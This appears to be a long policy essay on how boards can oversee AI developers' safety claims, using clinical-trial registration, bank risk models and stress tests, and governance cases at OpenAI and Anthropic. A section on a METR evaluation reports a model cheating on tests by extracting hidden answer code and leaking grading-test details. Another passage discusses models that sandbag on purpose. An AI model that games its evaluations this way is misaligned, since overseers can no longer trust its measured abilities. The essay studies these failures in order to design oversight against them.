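*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared 55 large trials of drugs and supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 had been registered beforehand, and 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. All 25 trials published later were registered before publication, and only two (8%) found such a benefit. Yet 12 of those 25 found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular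 measure. If the researchers had been free to choose the primary outcome afterward, nearly half of the later trials might have reported a success.

Registration may not fully explain the drop, and Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that it was the cause. They point out that ordinary heart care had improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit, and that the institute had become more involved in designing and running trials. The use of placebos had hardly changed, and they thought a shortage of good new drugs was an unlikely explanation because nearly all the treatments had been studied before.

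Their lists of trials suggest two more reasons for caution. Eighteen of the 25 later trials began before 2000, the year the registry opened to the public, so many researchers probably registered after their trials were under way. The earlier trials also more often measured things like weight or the narrowing of an artery, which are easier to change than the number of deaths. But this second difference can't explain everything, because by a rough count, seven of 14 earlier trials that measured deaths, heart attacks or similar events found a benefit, compared with one of 21 later ones.

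Null results are also common in very large trials generally. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* covers 120 such trials, and 33 of them significantly favored the treatment on the primary outcome. Registration probably accounts for some of the fall from 57% to 8%, but nobody can say how much.

Registering an outcome does not guarantee that researchers will report it. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked all 67 trial reports that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015 against the trials' protocols or registry entries. The trials' researchers had correctly reported 76% of the primary outcomes they had specified and 55% of the secondary ones, and had added 365 outcomes without saying that these were new.

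Goldacre and colleagues counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the researchers openly declared the change. Even so, 58 of the 67 trials needed a correction. The team wrote to the journals about all 58, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received, although all five journals were listed as endorsing the reporting standard that the trials had breached.

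A board that files a pre-registered metric and never looks at it again could easily have the same experience. Each comparison took the team between one and seven hours, and most of the work was matching two documents. A director or her assistant could do much of this for an AI evaluation, with an adviser's help where the wording had changed.

### Banks that measured their own risk

In January 2012 the Chief Investment Office, a unit of JPMorgan Chase, was exceeding its $95 million limit on *value at risk*, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on a bad day. Its trades pushed the whole bank over the bank's $125 million limit, and the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, approved a temporary increase.

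At the end of the month the office switched to a new risk model. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported in 2013 that the change cut the office's estimated value at risk for 27 January from $132 million to $66 million. This put the office comfortably within its limit, even though its trades were the same. One of its traders had become known as the "London Whale" for the size of his positions, which eventually lost at least $6.2 billion.

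The bank had a respectable reason for the change, because it believed the old model overstated the risk and had been working on the new one since 2011. But its own inquiry later found that staff had to copy data between spreadsheets by hand, and that one formula divided by a sum instead of an average, which made markets look calmer than they were. In May the bank went back to the old model and nearly doubled its published risk figure for the first quarter.

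A director would have needed advanced mathematics to find the error in the formula, but even without it she could have asked why the estimate had halved within days of a breach, or asked for both figures until someone had explained the difference. The Senate investigators also counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits in the first four months of 2012. The bank had set these limits in advance, but breaching them had few consequences.

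Regulators let large banks use their own models to calculate how much *capital* they need, meaning money from shareholders that can absorb losses. A bank that estimates a lower risk of default on a loan can hold less capital against it. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) examined individual loans in Germany and found that banks systematically underreported risk, especially those with most to gain from doing so. A working-paper version found that actual default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points higher than the banks' estimates.

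Supervisors had to approve these models before banks could use them, so prior approval did not prevent the bias. Fixing a method in advance helps little if the company designs it and supplies the data. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025), in *Model-Based Capital Regulation*, favor simpler rules such as a leverage ratio, which compares a bank's capital with its total assets and requires no estimate of risk. A leverage ratio is harder to manipulate but less precise, since it treats a government bond and a risky loan alike. An AI regulator would face a similar choice between a crude count, such as the number of confirmed jailbreaks, and a sophisticated estimate that only the developer can calculate.

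### A test that nobody updated

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two companies at the center of American housing finance, had to pass a government *stress test*, a calculation of whether they could survive a severe downturn. The law required their regulator to publish the test in enough detail for anyone with the data to run it. When the test took effect in 2002, prominent economists concluded that a company meeting the standard had an "effectively zero" risk of insolvency.

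Both companies passed comfortably for 24 quarters in a row. In September 2008 the government took them over as insolvent, and they eventually received $187.5 billion from the Treasury. Frame, Gerardi and Willen, in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, rebuilt the part of the test that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages to find out what had gone wrong. They found that:

- The regulator had estimated its model from mortgages made between 1979 and 1997 and never updated it. During the crisis, defaults were four to five times as high as the model predicted.
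- The test assumed that house prices would fall by 11% from their peak, and that they would rise slightly for the first ten quarters. They actually fell by 18%.
- The test covered only existing loans, but more than half of the two companies' mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 or 2007.

Simply re-estimating the model every quarter and adding variables such as credit scores would have revealed a shortage of capital about a year earlier. With the house prices that actually followed, the model would have shown the shortage at the end of 2006.

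Publication may help explain why the regulator never updated the test. Any material change required another cumbersome round of rulemaking, and the two companies had powerful friends in Congress, which controlled the regulator's budget. Frame and colleagues argue that full disclosure turned the test into a compliance exercise and would have let the companies take risks that the model captured poorly.

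The Federal Reserve has faced much the same argument over its stress tests of large banks, which help set how much capital the banks must hold. Banking groups sued in December 2024 to gain more say over the tests. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed publishing its models and inviting comments on them. Bowman (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, argued that secrecy had left banks with unpredictable requirements and no meaningful appeal, and that public feedback would make the models more reliable. Waller (2025), another governor, also expected publication to build confidence that the tests were fair.

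Barr (2025), the governor who opposed the plan, warned of "illusory comfort in the resilience of the system". He expected banks to move into assets whose risks the published models underestimated, and to adjust their balance sheets to look better in the test. He also predicted a "one-way ratchet", because banks would object to changes that raised their requirements and keep quiet about those that lowered them. Three of the proposed models would have raised projected capital by about $115 billion in the 2024 or 2025 tests, though the Federal Reserve expected a change to a fourth model to offset most of this. Barr has also cited the Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac test as a precedent, according to American Banker's *Fed's Barr "worried" about stress test changes for big banks*.

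The change first delayed the updating of banks' capital requirements. In February 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) kept the existing requirements until 2027 so that it could consider comments on the models before calculating new requirements. Barr (2026) objected in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* that this froze requirements at outdated levels.

The board approved the final rules on 30 September 2026 by six votes to one (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). It will seek comments every year and average each bank's results over two years. According to 鲍's report on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, the averaging starts in 2028, and the Federal Reserve expects the changes to cut yearly swings in requirements by about half without materially changing the overall level. Averaging makes requirements steadier,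 but a sudden deterioration counts for only half in its first year. For AI models, which developers replace every few months, that loss of sensitivity would outweigh the added stability.

A developer should know the test method and the pass mark in advance, because otherwise it can't plan and has good reason to call a failure arbitrary. It doesn't need to know the exact questions, so the overseer can record them before the test and show them to the developer only afterward.

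### How developers have rewritten their thresholds

AI developers publish their safety frameworks before testing most of the models the frameworks cover, which resembles pre-registration. However, developers can rewrite the frameworks. Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published its equivalent, the Preparedness Framework, that December. The table lists some of the main changes since then.

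| Date | Change | Developer's reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2024 | At Anthropic, a certain ability to act autonomously now leads to more testing, where it used to require stronger safeguards. | The ability would not by itself make those safeguards necessary. |
| October 2024 | Anthropic allows six months between full rounds of testing instead of three. | Shorter intervals encourage rushed, lower-quality tests. |
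| April 2025 | OpenAI removes persuasion from the risks for which it sets thresholds. | Its other policies deal with persuasion better. |
| February 2026 | Anthropic relies less on thresholds and more on assessments of overall risk. | It often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. |

All four changes in the table loosened the rules for the developer, though the reason for each is plausible. Not every change outside the table did the same. In October 2024, Anthropic also added a threshold for automating AI research, which it later split into two levels.

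OpenAI's 2025 version also allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. The company must first confirm that the risks have changed and say publicly that it is adjusting its requirements. An overseer could easily check for the public statement, but would need technical help to judge whether the risks had changed.

A developer can also keep a threshold but change how it tests whether a model has reached it, which is harder for an outsider to notice. When Anthropic revised its policy in 2024, it acknowledged that it had already replaced the old version's placeholder tasks for testing autonomy. It considered the new tasks a stronger test and the old wording ambiguous. By February 2026 it was relying mainly on the survey of 16 employees.

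Changes like these do not prove bad faith, and neither did JPMorgan's new model. A director can still ask when the developer decided on the change, whether it already had results for the model now up for release, and whether that model would have passed under the old rule.

### GPT-5.6 Sol

METR often summarizes a model's abilities as a *50% time horizon*. It gives the model software tasks, estimates how long each would take a human expert, and calculates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the result depended almost entirely on how METR counted cheating.

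METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. It detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others, its intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests METR would use to grade it.

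| How METR counted cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

If a board had set a pass mark of 24 hours, the model would have failed by the second and third methods. It would have passed by the first only if the board had agreed to use the central estimate, because the upper end of the range is 40 hours. A developer free to choose the counting rule after seeing the results could easily have found a reassuring number.

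METR had a standard rule for scoring attempts in which the model cheated, and it also published the results under two alternative rules. It considered none of the three results robust measurements. Counting cheating as failure may understate what a model could do without cheating, while counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding those attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

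METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. The conclusion may well be right, but METR based it on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, rather than on the measure it had planned to use. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, partly because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information.

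A pre-registered metric needs three possible results: pass, fail and invalid. The board should record in advance what would make the test invalid, such as the model cheating on more than a certain share of tasks, and treat an invalid test as not passed. Otherwise a developer whose model makes the test invalid can rely instead on whatever other evidence looks favorable.

### Keeping a fixed measure useful

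Critics of fixed measures worry that companies will learn to game them or that the measures will go out of date. Barr has both concerns about fixed measures for the banks. The Fannie Mae test suggests he is right, though the regulator there never changed its model while the test was in use. A board can leave much less time for either problem to develop by fixing a measure for a single release and choosing a better one for the next.

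Hidden test questions are harder to game, because developers can't train a model on questions they haven't seen. An overseer can also compare the model's scores on hidden and published questions of similar difficulty. In a test of good behavior, a much higher score on the published questions suggests that the developer trained for the test. Someone other than the developer should hold the hidden questions and replace them regularly, because each test on the developer's own computers may expose them. A model with the right tools may also find what its testers have hidden, as GPT-5.6 Sol showed, so the adviser should check the logs for attempts to do so.

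When a measure goes out of date, the developer should be able to propose a dated amendment with a written reason. A sensible rule would apply stricter amendments at once and looser ones only from the next model onward, so that no developer can relax a test its current model is about to fail. The overseer should also count how many amendments made the test easier and how many made it harder. If nearly all of them made it easier, that may be a sign of Barr's ratchet, even if each amendment looked reasonable when the developer proposed it.

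The remedy that requires the least expertise is to report the old and new measures side by side for at least one release. At JPMorgan, directors would have known where to start asking questions if they had seen a single page showing $132 million under the old model, $66 million under the new one and a limit of $95 million. Running two tests costs more, and sometimes the old one is no longer informative, for example when every model gets the top score. In that case, the developer can also run the new test on its previous model, so the board can at least see whether the risk is rising.

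None of these remedies helps if a model detects a test and underperforms on purpose. It will pass a pre-registered test as easily as any other, so fixing the measure in advance hardly lowers the rate at which such false capability claims pass. Fixing the measure works better for claims about safeguards and processes. For example, a board could record that it will check 59 randomly chosen changes to a filter and expect a second engineer's approval on every one. That measure is unlikely to go out of date soon, and a company that games it by having a second engineer approve every change has still done some of what the board wanted.

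An overall judgment such as "very low risk" has no natural measure, but an overseer and a developer can agree beforehand on which events should change it. If Anthropic's board had recorded in advance what kind of incident should raise the estimate of misalignment risk, and to what level, the directors could have checked the company's move from "very low" to "low" against that record.

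## Board risk committees: members, expertise and reporting lines

An agreed list of events that should raise a risk estimate helps a board only if someone tells the directors when one of those events happens. Many boards leave this to a risk committee, a small group of directors who monitor the company's main risks on behalf of the full board. The White House Accord calls for something similar from its signatories.

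A stronger risk committee can mean one with more expertise, more independence or better reporting lines. *Expertise* is the ability to judge a technical claim. *Independence* means having nothing to gain from approving the claim. A *reporting line* is a route by which someone who knows of a problem can tell the directors without going through the people responsible for it.

| What the board has | False claims it helps to stop | How it can fail |
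| --- | --- | --- |
| Expertise | A capability claim based on a weak test | The expert shares the developer's assumptions, and other directors defer to her. |
| Independence | A claim that management badly wants approved | The director sees only what management shows her. |
| A reporting line | A process claim that some employees know is false | Employees are afraid to use it, or directors ignore what they hear. |

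A company's board can have expertise, financial independence or independent access to information without having the others. The chief scientist may understand the models better than anyone else on the board but own a fortune in company shares. A retired judge who owns no shares can approve a false safety claim in good faith if the chief executive controls everything she reads.

A second reporting line can make a board much more likely to hear about a safety problem, even if its members gain no technical expertise. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that an engineer finds that a filter is off for some users, and the news has to pass through three managers, each of whom passes on bad news 70% of the time. It reaches the board 34% of the time. If the engineer also tells the board's committee directly 70% of the time, regardless of what the managers do, the figure rises to 80%.

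### Risk officers and directors in the banking crisis

Banks provide the best data on these questions, because hundreds of them went through the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 with different boards and ways of controlling risk. Some had a chief risk officer, an executive who measures the bank's risks and tries to keep them within limits.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, built an index of how strong and independent the risk function was at 72 American bank holding companies, which held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. The index included whether a bank had an officer in charge of risk and how important that officer was. During the financial crisis, banks that had scored higher beforehand had fewer bad loans, higher returns and lower *tail risk* (the average loss on a bank's shares over the worst 5% of trading days in a year). From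 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was also associated with lower tail risk in the next.

*Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) examined whom the risk officer reported to at 372 American banks in 2006 and how those banks performed from July 2007 to the end of 2008. Banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board had significantly better share returns and returns on equity than the others, and banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive did significantly worse. The study also examined other risk arrangements, including whether the officer sat on the executive board, which was true at only 49 of the banks, and whether the bank had a dedicated risk committee, but most of these arrangements made no clear difference.

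Bernadette Minton, Jérôme Taillard and Rohan Williamson studied American banks in a 2014 paper. According to Aebi and colleagues' summary of a 2010 draft, banks with more financial expertise on the board took more risk and performed better before the crisis, then performed worse during it. The directors may have fully understood the risks and backed them because they were profitable. The worry for an AI company is that expert directors could see a danger clearly and accept it on everyone else's behalf.

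Evidence on board independence is mixed. A study of 296 financial firms in 30 countries found that firms with more independent boards had worse share returns in the crisis, while another, of about 300 American banks, found that they did better. In the first study, firms with more independent boards raised more new capital during the crisis, which hurt existing shareholders but protected creditors. An overseer worried about harm to the public might prefer those boards despite the lower returns.

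None of these studies can show that a reporting line or an expert caused the results associated with it. Cautious banks may choose both safer loans and stronger risk officers, in which case giving a reckless bank a strong risk officer might change little. Ellul and Yerramilli found some support for this explanation in the Russian financial crisis of 1998. The banks with the highest tail risk that year had weaker risk functions over the next decade and did not strengthen them more than other banks did. But a bank that plans to take large risks may also hire a strong risk officer to manage them, which would make the officer look less useful than she is.

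Ellul and Yerramilli partly dealt with this by comparing each bank with itself over time, so that a permanently cautious culture could not explain the result. But a bank whose managers have just had a fright may cut its risks and promote its risk officer in the same year. Further statistical tests suggested that such changes in attitude did not explain the whole pattern, though the researchers still thought it very difficult to separate the explanations.

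The study of reporting lines is weaker on this point because it compares different banks in a single crisis. The same doubt applies to expert directors, since a bank that planned to trade more complicated products would have had good reason to recruit people who understood them. All these studies measure losses and returns, not how often a board accepted a false statement about risk, so they provide no false-pass rate.

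The existence of a risk committee is weak evidence that a company controls its risks well. Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues found in *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* that setting one up did not reduce a bank's risk on average. They argue that a committee can still be valuable, and many large, complex banks had one before the law required it. A survey of 20 large banks, which Aebi and colleagues cite, found that most had a risk committee in 2007, but that most of these committees met very rarely and had too few independent, financially knowledgeable members. A committee also needs someone to report to it, and Silicon Valley Bank had no chief risk officer for much of the year before it failed.

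Given these studies, it is sensible to ask for a direct reporting line to the board if a developer's head of safety reports only to the chief executive. This costs little, and the evidence for it from banks is somewhat better than the evidence for adding an expert.

### What Delaware law requires of directors

Many large American companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit arm, are incorporated in Delaware. Directors of Delaware companies have a *duty of oversight*, which courts trace to a 1996 case about Caremark, a health care company. Caremark had paid about $250 million after investigations into payments to doctors who referred patients to it, and shareholders argued that the directors should have prevented the violations. The judge, William Allen, approved a modest settlement because he thought the shareholders would probably lose. He thought directors had to try in good faith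 to ensure that the company had a reasonable system for getting important information to them.

Delaware's Supreme Court adopted this approach in 2006. It said directors breach the duty if they completely fail to set up a reporting system, or if they set one up and then consciously ignore it. Shareholders have to show bad faith, so carelessness is not enough. Allen had warned that such claims might be the hardest in corporate law to win, and for years courts dismissed nearly all of them at the first stage.

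In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a shareholder's suit over board oversight survived a motion to dismiss. Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice cream maker, had a listeria outbreak in 2015 that killed three people. According to the complaint, the board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss food safety and no rule requiring managers to report problems. Managers had received worrying test results, but the board's minutes contained no sign that anyone had told the directors.

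Blue Bell replied that it followed government food rules and that managers regularly briefed the board on operations. The Supreme Court still let the case proceed, without deciding whether the allegations were true. It reasoned that food safety was "mission critical" for a company that sold only ice cream, so the board needed its own way of monitoring it.

The Boeing case followed the crashes of two 737 MAX aircraft in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. In 2021 a Delaware judge, Morgan Zurn, allowed shareholders to sue the directors. The shareholders alleged that no board committee had direct responsibility for aircraft safety, that the board did not regularly discuss it, and that employees' safety complaints had no way of reaching the directors. They also alleged that after the first crash the board treated it mainly as a publicity and legal problem. The directors settled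 without admitting wrongdoing. Insurers paid $237.5 million, and Boeing agreed to add a director with relevant safety or engineering experience and to appoint an ombudsperson to hear employees' concerns.

Judging by these cases, an AI developer's board would be unwise to go without:

- a committee, or a regular place on the full board's agenda, for the safety of its models
- a rule about which problems managers must report to it, and how quickly
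- a route for employees' concerns that does not depend on their managers
- minutes that record what the directors heard and what they asked.

A director needs no technical training to set up any of this, and the courts in these cases did not ask whether the directors understood bacteria or flight-control software. The law also requires little of directors once they have the information. If a committee reads that a model's risk is "very low", discusses the report and honestly believes it, the directors have probably met their duty even if the claim is false.

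Delaware law encourages directors to rely on others. Gesser, Juergens and Regner explain in *Board Oversight of AI* that section 141(e) of the state's corporate code fully protects directors who rely in good faith on experts. The directors must reasonably believe that the matter is within the expert's competence, and the company must have chosen the expert with reasonable care. But the section also covers reports from the company's own officers and employees, so directors can be fully protected while relying on the same safety team that wrote the claim, and a board that satisfies the law could still approve most false capability claims.

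### OpenAI's board in 2023

In November 2023 OpenAI was a nonprofit whose six-member board controlled a for-profit company. Three members worked at OpenAI: chief executive Sam Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The three outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

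On 17 November the outsiders and Sutskever removed Altman, stating that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Employees threatened to leave en masse, and he returned five days later. Of the four directors who had removed him, only D'Angelo stayed on the board. The four included one of the world's best-known AI researchers and three people who did not work for the company. They had the legal power to dismiss its chief executive but, by their own account, lacked information they could trust.

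In a 2024 podcast interview, Toner said that the board had learned about ChatGPT on Twitter and that Altman had an innocent-sounding explanation for each complaint (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). She also said that he had several times given directors inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes, which made it "basically impossible" for them to know how well those processes worked (Fortune, 2024).

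The new board disagreed. It had hired the law firm WilmerHale, whose review drew on more than 30,000 documents and dozens of interviews. Fortune reported the firm's conclusions that trust between Altman and the directors had broken down and that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". According to OpenAI's summary of the review, the decision to remove him did not come from concerns about product safety or the pace of development.

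Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, two of the new directors, wrote in *The Economist* that they had found Altman highly forthcoming over six months of nearly daily contact. They pointed out that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, using a model that had been available for more than eight months. Toner complained that the company never published the review in full, The Decoder reports.

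These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Toner said that the dispute was about honesty, not an alarming technical advance. Directors would be right to distrust a chief executive who misled them about a model's review, even if the model was safe.

### The testimony in *Musk v. OpenAI*

The dispute came up again in 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins reached a federal court in Oakland. Musk had cofounded OpenAI and now owned a competitor. On 6 May the jury watched recorded testimony from Toner and from Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, who had since founded her own AI company.

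Toner testified that she learned about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter. According to Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, she wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board not being well informed. She had concluded that Altman had little interest in helping the directors oversee the company. Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the whole board had voiced extreme concern about the launch. Zilis is the mother of four of Musk's children and works for one of his companies.

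Murati testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go before the deployment safety board, an internal group that reviews models before release. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered no when asked whether he had been telling the truth. According to Lenz, she testified that she had checked with the company's lawyer Jason Kwon and found the statement to be false. TokenFeed reports that she then sent the model through the safety board anyway.

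Murati criticized Altman, but she had wanted him to stay as chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller explanation of why they removed him, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). She also testified that the board had not followed a process people could trust.

Asked under cross-examination whether he had misled people in business, Altman replied "I do not think so", according to DW. According to Lopatto and Field (2026), he testified that the directors had told him only that he had not been consistently candid, and he expressed regret for "misunderstandings" with them. In these reported answers, he did not address what he told Murati about the safety review.

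On 18 May the jury found, after less than two hours, that Musk had sued too late, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026). The verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed Musk's claims, so the trial did not settle who was right. Musk said he would appeal.

### A claim that one phone call could test

"The lawyers say this model doesn't need a safety review" is a process claim. If Murati's account is right, she learned it was false by asking the lawyer, which any director could have done. A director could also have asked for lists of every model the company had released and every safety board review, and compared the dates.

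Such lists would have helped settle whether GPT-4 Turbo had a safety review before its release, which the trial left unclear. Piedmont Exedra reports that Musk's lawyer claimed Altman had released the model without one. If Murati meant the same model, then by her reported account the review did take place. A dated entry in the safety board's records would show which account is correct.

A second incident was just as easy to check. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the deployment safety board had evaluated it. She did not think the model was very dangerous but wanted the process to be followed reliably, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. David Schizer, a law professor whom Musk's side paid to testify about nonprofit boards,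 said that a board could not accept a skipped review even if the model turned out to be safe. When a lawyer for Microsoft suggested on cross-examination that he knew nothing about AI, Schizer replied that he didn't need to know about it.

At least one OpenAI director checked a safety claim made to the board, according to a 2025 report by Keach Hagey in *The Wall Street Journal*. Sam Altman had told the directors that a safety board had approved three additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for proof and found that it had approved only one.

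However, directors can ask for proof only about releases they know of, and the ChatGPT launch shows how easily they can miss one. OpenAI's defenders reasonably argue that a new interface for an old model may not have looked important enough to report. A board can avoid that argument by requiring managers, for example, to tell directors about every public release at least a week ahead and attach the record of its safety review. Some of these notices would cover minor releases, but nobody would have to guess in advance which releases would have a major effect on the industry.

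Records would also have helped OpenAI's directors in November 2023. They removed Altman over a pattern of behavior they felt unable to explain in public, and within days most of the staff sided with him. The directors could have explained a document showing that a required review had not taken place much more easily than a loss of trust.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with chief executive Sam Altman as a member, and made it independent of management that September. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) named four members: the chair, Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University; Adam D'Angelo; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, formerly Sony's general counsel. The company's leaders brief the committee on safety evaluations before major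 releases, and the committee, together with the full board, can delay a release until its concerns are addressed.

The committee became more important in October 2025, when the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed to let OpenAI restructure. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the for-profit company, and the committee belongs to the Foundation's board. OpenAI promised that decisions about safety and security would put those concerns before financial considerations. O'Brien (2025) reports in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* that Kolter sits only on the Foundation's board, but can attend all the company's board meetings and see the information it receives about AI safety.

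Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever stopped a release or demanded changes to one, because its proceedings are confidential. Outsiders don't know whether it has ever refused to approve a model, so they can't learn much from its approval. The committee could publish how many releases it delayed each year without revealing secrets.

In September 2026, OpenAI held back a new model that, in the company's words, "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization" (Parks, 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*). This shows that somebody at OpenAI could stop a release, but not whether the committee had to insist or management decided alone.

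Earlier that month, Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the committee. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, helped develop the method of training models on human feedback, and later advised the American government's AI testing center. The OpenAI Foundation describes him as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate. He has kept his government role but will recuse himself there from all matters involving OpenAI and all model evaluations. He is a nonvoting observer on the company's own board.

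The agreement with California required the Foundation to add a director who was not on the company's board. Christiano's appointment met that condition about six weeks before the deadline, according to the *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a website critical of OpenAI. The website also reports that only two of the Foundation's 11 directors, Christiano and Kolter, are not on the company's board. The other nine have to judge whether to delay a release for safety reasons while also having duties to the company that would profit from the release.

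The committee now has the power to act and two members who could follow a technical argument in detail. Its weakest point is probably how it gets information. Most of what it hears comes from the company's leaders, although OpenAI said the committee would also meet regularly with the safety and security teams. OpenAI could copy the arrangement associated with better results at banks by having its head of safety report directly to the committee. The committee would also benefit from having its own staff. Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode, one of OpenAI's sharpest critics, told O'Brien that he was cautiously optimistic about the committee if it could hire some.

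Employees must also feel safe using a reporting line. Until 2024, people leaving OpenAI could lose shares they had already earned if they broke an agreement not to criticize the company. Altman said he had not known about this and was embarrassed by it, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares. Koch (2026) argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that more recent firings at OpenAI expose the risks of self-policing. Koch works with AI whistleblowers and so hears mostly from people with grievances, but an engineer deciding whether to call a director will also be thinking about those firings.

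### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic separates independence from expertise more sharply. The trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust cannot profit from a release. When the company announced the first five in 2023, four came from policy, charity and global health. The exception, Christiano, left in 2024 to work for the government. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the Trust's terms without the trustees' consent.

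The trustees can request an outside review of a risk report, which is a faster way to test a safety claim than choosing directors. They had not done so for the August 2026 report, perhaps because METR was already reviewing parts of it. But METR did so on terms it had agreed with Anthropic. If the trustees had commissioned the review, they could have chosen the questions and asked to receive the complete version themselves. They could have requested it without technical knowledge or any particular suspicion.

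### Internal audit

Most large companies already have an *internal audit* department, whose employees test whether the company's controls work and report directly to the board so that managers can't suppress the results. Unlike external auditors, who visit for a time, internal auditors are there all year, and they are supposed to have unrestricted access to the company's information.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes three levels at which an internal audit department could work at an AI developer.

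| Level | What the auditor checks | Demands on the auditor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Whether tests for dangerous abilities and filters are reliable | Scarce AI specialists and frequent repetition |
| System | Whether access controls, logs and monitoring work in practice | Mostly ordinary skills in auditing computer security |
| Governance | Whether safety committees, release approvals and rules for reporting problems work as written | Established audit methods and few technical tools |

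An audit at the governance level would have covered both disputed reviews at OpenAI. The auditor would have routinely compared release dates with review dates and sent any mismatch to the board. Because developers release few major models, she could check every release instead of a sample. Gomez and colleagues put the interval between major releases at roughly 110 days. An annual audit would therefore cover about three releases, but it could report a skipped review many months too late, so a check before each release would be more useful.

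Internal auditors are employees, and a chief executive who controls their careers can make their work difficult even if they formally report to the board. Gomez and colleagues cite earlier work by Jonas Schuett, who worried about how independent internal auditors could be at fast-moving companies with powerful founders. One compromise is to employ a head of audit and bring in outside specialists for particular jobs. The board itself should set the head of audit's pay and decide whether to dismiss her.

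Developers that have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must make someone responsible for assessing how well they manage systemic risk, and must report the results to the board or an equivalent body. They can choose who does the assessment.

### Whether boards need an AI expert

Gesser and two colleagues, partners at the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, doubt that most boards should add an AI expert. Few people both know AI deeply and are qualified to direct a public company, and many of them have investments or business ties in the industry. Other directors may also defer to the expert and stop learning about AI themselves. Boards can instead rely on managers and outside advisers. The lawyers would still welcome an expert who was otherwise a good director.

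Their advice is for companies in general, except the very small share whose business depends fundamentally on AI. The clearest examples are the companies that build the most capable models. Directors of these companies hear technical claims at nearly every meeting. An expert director can notice a missing test, ask a second question when the first answer is evasive, and help choose an outside adviser, all of which nonexperts do badly.

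A more serious objection to appointing an expert is that the other directors may defer to her. Suppose that five directors each have an independent 30% chance of spotting a particular false claim, and that any one of them can stop it. The claim passes 17% of the time. If an expert with a 60% chance replaces one of them and the others keep checking for themselves, it passes 10% of the time. If the others leave the checking to her, it passes 40% of the time, more than twice as often as before she joined. Real directors hear the same presentation and tend to miss the same things, so the other four add less than this calculation suggests. They add most on process claims, where the expert has no special advantage.

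Bank boards may make a similar substitution, treating directors' experience as a replacement for formal controls. Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with more independent directors from the financial industry had weaker risk functions. An expert director who believes she would notice a problem may see less need for a head of safety who can bypass the chief executive and report to the board.

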